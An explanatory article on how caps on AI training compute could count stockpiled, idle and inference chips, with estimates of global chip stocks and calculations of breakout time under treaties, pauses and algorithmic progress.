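# Should limits on AI computing power count chips and data held in reserve?

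## What does a cap on AI computing power limit?

A cap on AI computing power is a legal or treaty limit on the computation used to build AI systems, or on the machines that perform it. People who want to slow or pause the most advanced AI development often propose such caps because chips are easier to find and count than ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a treaty, points out that frontier models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. No general cap appears to be in force anywhere at the end of 2026, though there are related rules on reporting and exports.

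Suppose that two countries, A and B, agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each has 10,000 AI chips at work in its data centres and keeps its training runs well under the limit. Country B also has 90,000 identical chips in crates in a warehouse. Both countries comply with the agreement, since chips in crates perform no operations. But B is a greater threat to A than A is to B, and A's government knows it, because B could put ten times as many chips to work on a forbidden run if its government changed its mind. Whether B's stockpile is a violation depends on what the agreement counts, so the drafters of a cap have to settle that before they can set a meaningful number.

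### Totals, speeds and H100-equivalents

To train a model, a computer works through large amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. The same chips can usually do both, so a data centre that spends all day on inference could also be used for training. The monitoring scheme that Scher and colleagues propose starts with distinguishing the two.

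A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as one addition or one multiplication. The size of a training run is a total, in FLOP. The speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second. Writers often use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either, which causes a lot of confusion, but the difference is the one between kilometres and kilometres per hour. Four quantities connect the two:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time in seconds

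Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a real run achieves. Chips wait for data and for one another, so the fraction is always below one. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate training costs.

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares an AI chip's speed with that of the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, though this depends on precision, the number of bits used for each number. It performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16.

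If every chip is an H100 running at 50% utilisation, Country A would need about 230 days to reach 10^26 FLOP using all 10,000 of its chips. Country B would need about 23 days once it had installed its reserve. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break a limit and achieving the forbidden result. In this example, B's breakout time is far shorter than A's, even if installing the chips took months.

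The formula also helps distinguish the two kinds of cap. A cap on use limits what a party does, such as the total FLOP in one training run. A cap on capacity limits what a party holds, such as the number or combined speed of its chips, whether or not they are running. Under a cap on use, a party may acquire any amount of hardware as long as it stays within the limit on use. Under a cap on capacity, a party has less hardware but can run it for as long as it likes. Country A's 10,000 chips reach the forbidden total in under eight months. A cap on capacity by itself therefore delays a large run but does not prevent it.

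Country B's warehouse is an example of latent capacity, meaning chips, data, model weights or factories that are not being used for restricted training but could be. Chips that a party has acquired but not installed are a stockpile. Installed chips that are switched off or have no work to do are idle capacity. The counting rule is the provision that sets which of these count towards a limit, and by how much.

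### Four places to put the limit

A cap can apply to a run, a cluster, a party's total holdings or new production. The warehouse fares differently under each.

| Limit on | What the authority adds up | Installed chip, switched off | Chip in a crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Operations that go into one model | Does not count | Does not count |
| One cluster | Combined peak speed of connected chips at one site | Counts | Usually does not count |
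| Total holdings | Every chip a party has | Counts | Counts |
| New production | Chips that leave the factory after a set date | Counts only if newly made | Counts only if newly made |

Rule-makers tend to define a cluster by place and connection, because a very large training run works best on chips that exchange data at high speed. Under that definition, a chip that is switched off but still connected in a rack is part of the cluster, while a chip in a crate is not, at least until someone unpacks it. If A and B had agreed on a maximum of 20,000 chips per cluster, B would comply even with its warehouse stock untouched, and it could stay in compliance by spreading all 100,000 chips over five sites. Different wording could close part of this gap. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, as well as runs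 above 10^24 FLOP.

Only a limit on total holdings directly covers the chips in the warehouse. If the two countries agreed to a limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents each, B would be in breach without having trained anything. The closest example in recent law is an export rule, the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It set chip caps for a middle tier of countries, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, but a senior Commerce Department official then told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

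A freeze on new production would suit B best, because B would keep its 90,000 spare chips and A could no longer buy any to catch up. Senator Bernie Sanders and other US lawmakers proposed a different limit earlier in 2026, a moratorium on new AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. That would leave existing chips alone but could still hamper B, because its spare chips need halls, power and cooling to run.

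### Two thresholds that are not caps

The compute thresholds that come up most often in this debate are in the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order. A company that crossed one took on duties but could keep training, so these thresholds are not caps.

The European threshold counts computation that has been used. Under Article 51 of the Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classified as one "with systemic risk". Providers of all general-purpose models have obligations such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content, and providers of models with systemic risk have additional ones. The threshold is current law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026,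 after the Digital Omnibus amendments, and shows no change to this article.

The threshold is also flexible. A provider may contest the classification, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk by its own decision, according to its July 2025 guidelines (copy hosted by PPC Land, 2025). It also has to revise the threshold when necessary, for example when better algorithms or more efficient hardware have made it out of date.

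The European measure in Article 51 counts computation already used to train a model and does not depend on how many chips a company owns. Chips in a warehouse add nothing to the total, and neither does a data centre that stands idle or only runs inference. A company can derive a smaller model from a larger one by distillation (training the small model on the large one's outputs) or by quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). Under the guidelines, the original model's compute then also counts in deciding whether the smaller one is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

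President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed on 1 November 2023, created two kinds of reporting duty, one of which concerned models. Companies that were developing powerful "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to, had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

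The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Under the interim test, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity for training AI of 10^20 operations per second. An idle cluster was as reportable as a busy one, because the duty covered possession and a theoretical maximum doesn't depend on whether the machines are running. A cluster used only for inference would also count if its hardware could train AI at that speed. The duty would not have covered Country B's crates, because they held no connected machines.

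A cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second, the US threshold for reporting clusters, would take just under twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting models. At 50% utilisation, it would take about 23 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered machines that could train a reportable model within weeks, whatever their owners were using them for. A cluster half as fast could train the same model in twice the time without being reportable itself, though the model still would have been. A separate provision on foreign customers of US cloud companies combined the two tests. Its interim definition covered a model only if training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the speed threshold.

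The order left unclear at what precision companies should measure speed, as Data Center Dynamics noted in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. On the round figures above, a cluster of 60,000 H100s reaches 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, so the choice of precision determines whether it crosses the order's threshold. Any future cap on capacity would have to specify the precision, because an ambiguity that is a nuisance in a reporting duty would be a serious defect in a cap with penalties.

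None of this is binding now, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as his notice to Congress confirms (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

### The politics of caps at the end of 2026

American politicians and AI companies spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about whether to ban, pause or "pace" advanced AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability appear. It was written a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work.

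The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats have since won both chambers in the midterm elections, and TechRadar reports that Sanders will revive the bill in January. Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, is still president.

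Landes also reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Cappelletti's account doesn't include this figure, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is right, the bill contains something close to a temporary cap on use, under which a company could keep stockpiling chips during the pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes binding legislation to slow it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather have regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap computing power. He does not say where the thresholds should lie. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology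 companies signed in September, does not legally bind its signers, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* explains. A treaty is even further off, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how much of their computing power is idle and how they divide the rest among customers, safety work and research on more capable models. An independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from capabilities research to other uses, though the idle share stays at 7% in the paper's example. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in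 capability as AI systems improve AI, by about a year. Because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubled its chips could double its capabilities research and still comply, unless another rule limited the total.

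## What forms does unused AI capacity take, and how much is there?

Country B's crated chips are the simplest kind of latent capacity, but probably not the most important. By the end of 2025, companies had received AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s. No public source measures how many of those chips are idle. The unused stockpiles that anyone has estimated are fairly small, while millions of chips doing other work could switch to training.

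Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates computing power from company accounts, press reports and satellite images. Some of its estimates rest on assumptions about facts that enforcers of a cap would need to know, such as how long chips sit unused before anyone switches them on.

### Seven forms of latent capacity

The forms differ in how much the hardware still needs before it could join a large training run. The table lists them roughly from most to least ready.

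| Form | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Powered chips without work | A decision, plus training software and data |
| Chips busy with inference | Release from their current work, and sometimes faster connections between chips |
| Installed chips without electricity | Power, and often cooling |
| Chips in boxes | Servers, network equipment, a building, power and cooling |
| Clusters too small for the limit to cover | Connections to other clusters, and software that can cope with slow ones |
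| Stored components, such as memory and unpackaged processors | The other components and a factory to assemble them, then everything a boxed chip lacks |
| Factories | Materials and time to make the chips, then everything a boxed chip lacks |

Chips busy with inference are probably the largest form of unused capacity. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, had the use of between 1 million and 2.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That leaves 2.5 million to 4 million for Google's other uses, such as renting chips to customers, choosing advertisements and running AI features in search. Some of these chips are used for training too, because Google's customers include Anthropic. The range is wide because outsiders don't know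 how Google divides its chips.

To reassign these chips, Google would have to break contracts or shut down products, and a cluster it designed for inference might have slower connections than a large training run needs. The chips would not have to move, however. For example, Colossus 1, a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor, as its user.

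A counting rule would therefore have to specify whether a rented chip counts as its owner's capacity or its renter's. Epoch AI counts it as the owner's, and in early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic rented the great majority of the chips they used. A limit on total holdings that followed the same rule would have attributed very little capacity to two of the leading developers.

Small clusters are a different problem because many are already running. A limit that applies only above a certain size exempts every smaller cluster, and many data centres could house one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly the needs of 100 H100s. Only 335 to 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts. The estimate covers data centres of every kind, so it indicates how many could hold a small AI cluster, not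 how many do.

Small clusters lack a connection good enough to make them work as one machine, but some jobs can do without it. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that several members of an expert working group on how to monitor rented computing power were concerned about customers splitting jobs. They thought that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the threshold for monitoring might have to be ten times lower than the size of run that policymakers want to control.

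### Slack and deliberate reserves

Some unused capacity is ordinary slack rather than a deliberate reserve. Operators take machines out of service for repairs and keep spares for the ones that fail. Customers want more computing at some hours than at others, and chips often arrive before the building or the grid connection is ready. A deliberate reserve is capacity that its owner could put to good use now but holds back for later.

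Cost is the best reason to think that most idle chips in private companies are slack. An AI chip costs $30,000 to $40,000 or more, and Epoch AI reasons that a fast-growing cloud company that bought its chips a full quarter early would have billions of dollars' worth of them in storage, earning nothing. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, Country B's 90,000 spare chips could bring in about $1.6 billion a year. A company with competitors would be reluctant to give up that income, but a government might accept the loss in exchange for a shorter breakout time, so the cost argument is much weaker for states.

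How long chips stay in storage is also evidence of whether they are slack. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, indicated in early 2025 that it began earning money from chips about three months after buying them. Epoch AI assumes that this delay had fallen to about five weeks by the end of that year. Slack would be a poor explanation if a company left chips in boxes for a year while it had a powered hall that was half empty.

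The owner's motive does not change what the chips can do, though. A chip in storage because a substation is late can be used in a forbidden run as soon as the substation opens. An agreement that exempted slack would exempt real capacity and give each party a reason to claim that its reserve was idle because of construction delays.

### What a utilisation figure measures

Utilisation can mean either the share of time that chips are busy or the share of peak speed that they achieve while working. The difference matters because people often treat low utilisation as evidence of spare capacity. Epoch AI uses the first meaning when it checks its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet against the company's revenue, assuming that customers pay for 80% of the available hours. Scher and colleagues use the second when they assume 50% utilisation for training.

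Suppose both figures hold for a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Over a year, the cluster performs 40% of the operations that its peak speed would allow (0.8 × 0.5). Only the free hours are available for extra work, and they amount to 20% of the total, or the full-time use of 2,000 chips. The rest of the 60% shortfall arises because working chips run below peak speed, as they would in a forbidden training run too. An outsider who saw only the 40% figure might mistake the whole shortfall for reserve capacity.

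If a site's chips are busy only a small share of the time, the site may just be new and still looking for customers. A high share can also mislead, because it includes inference chips that the owner could reassign.

Neither 80% nor 50% is a measurement of the industry. The 80% assumption gives an estimated revenue of $4.93 billion for CoreWeave in 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion, but if the assumed rent were lower, the chips would have to be busier to produce the same revenue. The 7% idle share in Larsen and Dean's example is also illustrative. A reliable figure would have to come from operators' records, through the kind of disclosure Larsen and Dean propose.

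### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates the stock of AI chips mainly from what chip makers earn and what each type of chip costs, along with company statements and analysts' reports. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its data for a world total of 20.2 million "chips", of which 15.7 million trace to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese firms and 3.36 million to other owners. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly 25% of the world total. Five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together own over 70% of the world total.

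The other owners include smaller cloud companies, research laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips and government-supported projects, so those 4.5 million chips should not be read as a hidden reserve. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That estimate is a judgement about what better records would show, and a chip with no known owner may well be in heavy use.

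For most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom. The data include delivered chips that are not online or that owners have retired. Retired chips matter for a cap because they may still work. Tang and Tran write that US data centres are already decommissioning the H200, a chip from the same generation as the H100. Owners could scrap those chips or keep them in reserve.

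Researchers know less about where the chips are. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems, which the paper estimates make up only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten put the coverage of a separate Epoch AI database of large data centres at 15%. By September 2026, that database had grown to 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even at these sites, satellite images and building permits show a facility's size much better than how its chips are being used.

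These totals go out of date quickly. The computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the stock grows at the same rate, it will be around 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

### Chips waiting for power

The best-known report of unused American chips comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Asked on a podcast in late 2025 whether the industry might end up with too much computing power, he said the real problem was electricity, and that a company short of it could end up with "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (Techzine, *Satya Nadella*). He said this was his problem at the time because he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and other infrastructure ready (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). His remarks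 are good evidence that Microsoft had chips in storage, but he didn't say how many.

The amount of electricity the chips need helps explain the shortage. By January 2026, Epoch AI had counted 15 million H100-equivalents, which together require more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

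CoreWeave is the only company with a published estimate of chips in storage. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 79,000 GPUs (AI chips of the kind Nvidia sells) waiting for power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI modeled this figure rather than counting chips. It estimated how much power CoreWeave would add in early 2026 and assumed that the company bought its chips about five weeks ahead.

The figure of 79,000 GPUs in storage also doesn't fit Epoch AI's other figures, which put CoreWeave's total at about 520,000 GPUs, with about 497,000 in operation. That leaves only 23,000 in storage, equivalent to 71,000 H100s, or about 8% of CoreWeave's total in H100-equivalents. The 79,000 is close to what the company would have needed for the whole first quarter of 2026, so it may overstate how many were in storage when the quarter began.

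If the world's stock of AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, deliveries from the latest quarter make up about a fifth of it. A one-quarter delay between delivery and operation would therefore leave about 20% of the stock waiting at any moment, and a five-week delay would leave about 8%. At the end of 2025, that would have been roughly 1.7 million to 4 million H100-equivalents, even if no one had planned a reserve. Both delays come from CoreWeave, and other companies may be faster or slower.

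Unused capacity also includes chips that have not yet reached a customer. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales, and Epoch AI leaves it out of the ownership totals. This figure is hard to convert into a number of chips because a manufacturer's inventory usually includes parts and unfinished products. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) separates Nvidia GPUs that are deployed from those that owners are installing or have only announced. A counting rule would need a similar distinction, because an announced chip may not exist yet.

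### China's chips

Estimates for China are weaker at every step. Press reports since 2025 have described new Chinese data centres as underused, but there is no reliable national figure for how much of their capacity is in use. Even the number of sites is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters, which run to July 2025, as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

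Epoch AI's estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ by a factor of about two. It estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting only chips they bought through official channels. In October 2026, it used customs and production records to estimate that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China.

Smuggling may explain much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding those to the official 1.12 million brings China's share at the end of 2025 to between 7% and 13%.

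Buyers who take legal risks to get smuggled chips probably want to use them soon, but some could be held in reserve, and they are hard to track. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. If the allegation is true, the missing chips could be running in China or sitting in a warehouse anywhere, and purchase records would not show which.

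Epoch AI assumes that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, sold every chip it produced, but acknowledges that this may be wrong. If it is, part of China's apparent stock is unsold chips. Huawei's chips may also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest, so hardware counted as one H100-equivalent may deliver less than an H100 would in a training run.

In January 2026 the US government opened a route for Nvidia to sell H200s to China, and some researchers estimate that the rules would allow just under a million, according to Tang and Tran. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100, so purchases on that scale would nearly double the official Chinese stock. Actual purchases may be smaller, because the Chinese government has reportedly limited imports and told some firms to buy a minimum share of domestic chips.

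### Components and factories

The clearest case of heavy Chinese buying before an export control involves high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. It comes in stacks that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, for about $1.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). New US controls then blocked most of that trade. At eight stacks per chip, the shipment would be enough for 875,000 chips.

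It is unknown how much of this memory is still in storage, since the buyers may have used a lot of it by now. Epoch AI's regular data on components do not help, because they are estimates of what the leading US chip designers consumed each quarter, not of what anyone holds. Data are also missing on how many processors companies have made or bought but not yet packaged (joined to memory in a finished chip).

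Factories are the least ready form of latent capacity, and spare capacity in one kind of factory is of little use without spare capacity in the others. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor production in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and network equipment, so a great deal of production could in principle switch to AI. But the same four companies took 80% to 85% of the advanced packaging at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that dominates it, and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025.

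Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Until it eases, a party trying to make many more AI chips would run out of memory long before it ran out of factory capacity for processors. A party with stored memory would have a head start, though older stacks might not suit the newest chips.

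## How quickly could unused chips produce a prohibited training run?

Once installed, Country B's 100,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in a month or less, while Country A's 10,000 would take most of a year. Those times don't include preparation, which can take longer than the training run if the chips are still in crates.

### The two parts of breakout time

Breakout time is preparation time plus running time:

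breakout time = preparation time + C / (N × P × u)

C is the number of FLOP the prohibited run needs, N is the number of chips, P is one chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The second part is the earlier formula for total FLOP, solved for time.

The examples here use P = 10^15, roughly the speed of an H100 at 16 bits, and u = 0.4. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, so every run here takes a quarter longer than it would under their assumption. At these values, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

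| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years, rather than five, to reach the draft's ban on training at 10^24 FLOP, because they assume 50% utilisation and faster 8-bit operations. On the same assumptions, the cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval and monitoring. An unmonitored cluster could therefore easily break that requirement but would struggle to break the ban.

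### What has to happen before the run starts

Providing power and buildings is probably the slowest part of preparing stockpiled chips for use. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre at around four months. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt site is 12 months. At a kilowatt per chip, Country B's 90,000 crated chips would need roughly 90 megawatts, so their hall would be much smaller than a gigawatt site.

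Suppose B builds the hall in four months and nothing else delays it. Its 100,000 chips would then finish the run in 29 days, about 149 days after the decision. B could finish slightly sooner by starting the run immediately on the 10,000 chips it already has in use. They would complete 41% of the run during construction, and the full 100,000 would finish the rest in 17 days, for a total of 137 days. In practice, expanding a run tenfold partway through would add some time. Country A, with only its 10,000 working chips, would need 289 days.

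If the hall took 12 months, however, the crated chips would be useless for this run, because B's 10,000 working chips would have finished it by then on their own. A stockpile shortens breakout only if its owner can get it running before the working chips finish the run. How soon the stockpiled chips can be housed and powered can therefore matter as much as how many there are.

Installed chips avoid the construction delay, but those in inference clusters may have connections too slow for a large training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let its technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips, so that they remain useful for inference but not for large-scale training. A party that wanted to break the treaty would then have to undo the restriction first, perhaps in front of inspectors.

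A party also needs training software, data and people who know how to run them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a government might find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. These requirements would delay a state starting from nothing, but would hardly delay a company that trains permitted models every month, since its staff and software are already in place.

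An operator that wants to train a model on chips running inference has to move their users elsewhere or cut them off. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a leading AI developer going at full speed gives half its computing power to research on more capable models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If that developer stopped its capability research and gave the spare half to customers, it could take the chips back later by giving those customers worse service. It would lose revenue and get a lot of complaints, which might warn other parties. A government that considered the run vital to national security would probably accept the lost revenue and the complaints.

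Most of the preparation for a prohibited run can take place before anyone decides to break the limit. A cap on use does not stop a party from building data halls, installing fast networks and testing its software on permitted runs. A party that has lawfully done all this would need almost no further preparation once it decided to break the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* raises a similar concern about agreements with a fixed end date, since developers who expect no renewal could spend the last months preparing to speed up.

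The other parties have less time to respond than the full breakout time, because they first have to notice the run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days. A party with 100,000 ready chips could start and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP between two updates, which is one reason the draft includes continuous on-site monitoring of large clusters.

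### How many chips would a one-year breakout allow?

Negotiators who want a minimum breakout time can solve the formula for the number of chips:

N = C / (P × u × (breakout time − preparation time))

If the target breakout time for a run of 10^26 FLOP is one year and preparation takes 30 days, 335 days remain for the run itself. The 30 days are an assumption for chips that are already installed. One chip performs about 1.16 × 10^22 operations in 335 days, so the limit is about 8,600 chips. With the same preparation time, the limit would be about 4,100 chips for a two-year breakout and about 2,700 for a three-year breakout.

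Koopmanschap and Barten call this kind of quantity a "compute threshold", above which a violation becomes possible. Under their approach, inspectors would have to verify the use of all computing power above the threshold. To calculate it, negotiators have to include in N every chip that the party could bring into the run in time. If they counted only chips now used for training, they would overestimate the breakout time of any party with a large inference business or a warehouse of unused chips.

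The limit is roughly 1/2,300 of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which was about 20 million H100-equivalents. If 190 countries each held the maximum, they would together have 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of that stock. CoreWeave's chips in storage, about 71,000 H100-equivalents on the lower estimate, could perform 10^26 operations in 41 days once running.

Raising the threshold a hundredfold, to 10^28 FLOP, would relax the limit, but the largest owners would still exceed it. With a one-year breakout time, an owner could hold about 860,000 chips, roughly a sixth of Google's fleet at the end of 2025.

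Today's large fleets therefore can't be left ready to train if breakout is to take a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips may make breakout time too short, and write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them. They still choose to keep the chips, because people benefit from running existing models, and they rely on verification and enforcement to make up for the short breakout time. Their draft would also allow limits on how many AI chips are produced each year, so that no party could build up a stock that shortened its breakout time after withdrawal.

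These calculations are much simpler than a real training run, and the errors do not all point the same way:

- The formula assumes that utilisation stays the same however many chips there are. Applied to the whole world stock, it gives 10^26 operations in about three and a half hours. No one could do that, because chips scattered over thousands of sites would spend most of their time waiting for one another. For very large numbers of chips, the real time is longer.
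- It assumes one successful run. Developers usually need experiments beforehand, and a large run may fail or produce a disappointing model.
- It assumes 16-bit operations. A party that trained at 8 bits could halve the running time, if the model was equally good.
- It assumes that training starts from nothing. A party that already has the weights of a capable model may need far fewer operations to reach the result it wants.

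The times are rough estimates that assume a competent party that already knows what it wants to train. They are more reliable for comparing reserves than for predicting a date.

### Better algorithms reduce the operations needed

A party that breaks a cap wants a capable model, and the number of training operations is only a proxy for capability. As researchers improve algorithms and training data, training a model of a given capability takes fewer operations. The time to perform 10^26 operations doesn't change, but the party may no longer need that many to get the model it wants.

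Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. Barnett cites newer work as well and gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The table applies both ends of that range to the 10,000 chips in the example and to the number of chips that a one-year breakout allows.

| Algorithmic progress | Running time on 10,000 chips | Chips allowed for a one-year breakout |
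|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 8,600 |
| One year at 3 times | 96 days | 2,900 |
| Two years at 3 times | 32 days | 960 |
| One year at 60 times | 5 days | 140 |

After two years at the lowest rate, 10,000 chips are about as dangerous as 90,000 were at the start. A fixed cap on capacity therefore becomes more permissive each year, even if everyone obeys it. To keep the breakout time constant, the parties would have to cut their holdings by two thirds every year, which few governments would agree to do.

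Barnett notes that chip limits would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. At a threefold gain each year, one H100 could do the work of today's 10,000 after a little over eight years. At a sixtyfold gain each year, it would take two years and three months. Depending on the rate, a cap could last most of a decade or be obsolete before the parties agree on inspections.

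Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A secret discovery of that size would shorten a 289-day training run to 40 days. Other parties might have no warning, because the discovery would not show up in a chip register.

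These rates come from a period of mostly unrestricted research, and a pause that also restricted research should slow them. Scher and colleagues think such restrictions are necessary, and so does Barnett, who suggests that any pause longer than a few months would need some. Even a perfect restriction would leave the parties with everything researchers had discovered before it began.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

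If an agreement stops training but not chip purchases, breakout time also falls because N rises. Gan models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop capability research while their computing power continues to double every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of full compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The time falls because the follower has more chips, even though the gap between the two countries' best models has not changed.

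An inspection system that is fast enough when a pause begins can therefore become too slow later. If inspectors took ten months to discover a secret programme, the leader could still respond in time to one launched at the start of the pause, but a follower that launched one a year later would catch up before they found it. The time needed to catch up also starts out shorter when the rivals are more equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months at the start of the pause.

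Computing power grows sixteenfold over Gan's two years, but the catch-up time falls only by about half. Under the breakout formula, sixteen times as many chips would finish a run in a sixteenth of the time. Much of the difference comes from Gan's assumption that research has diminishing returns, so that four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. A reserve of chips is more useful to a party that already knows how to train the model it wants than to one that still has research to do.

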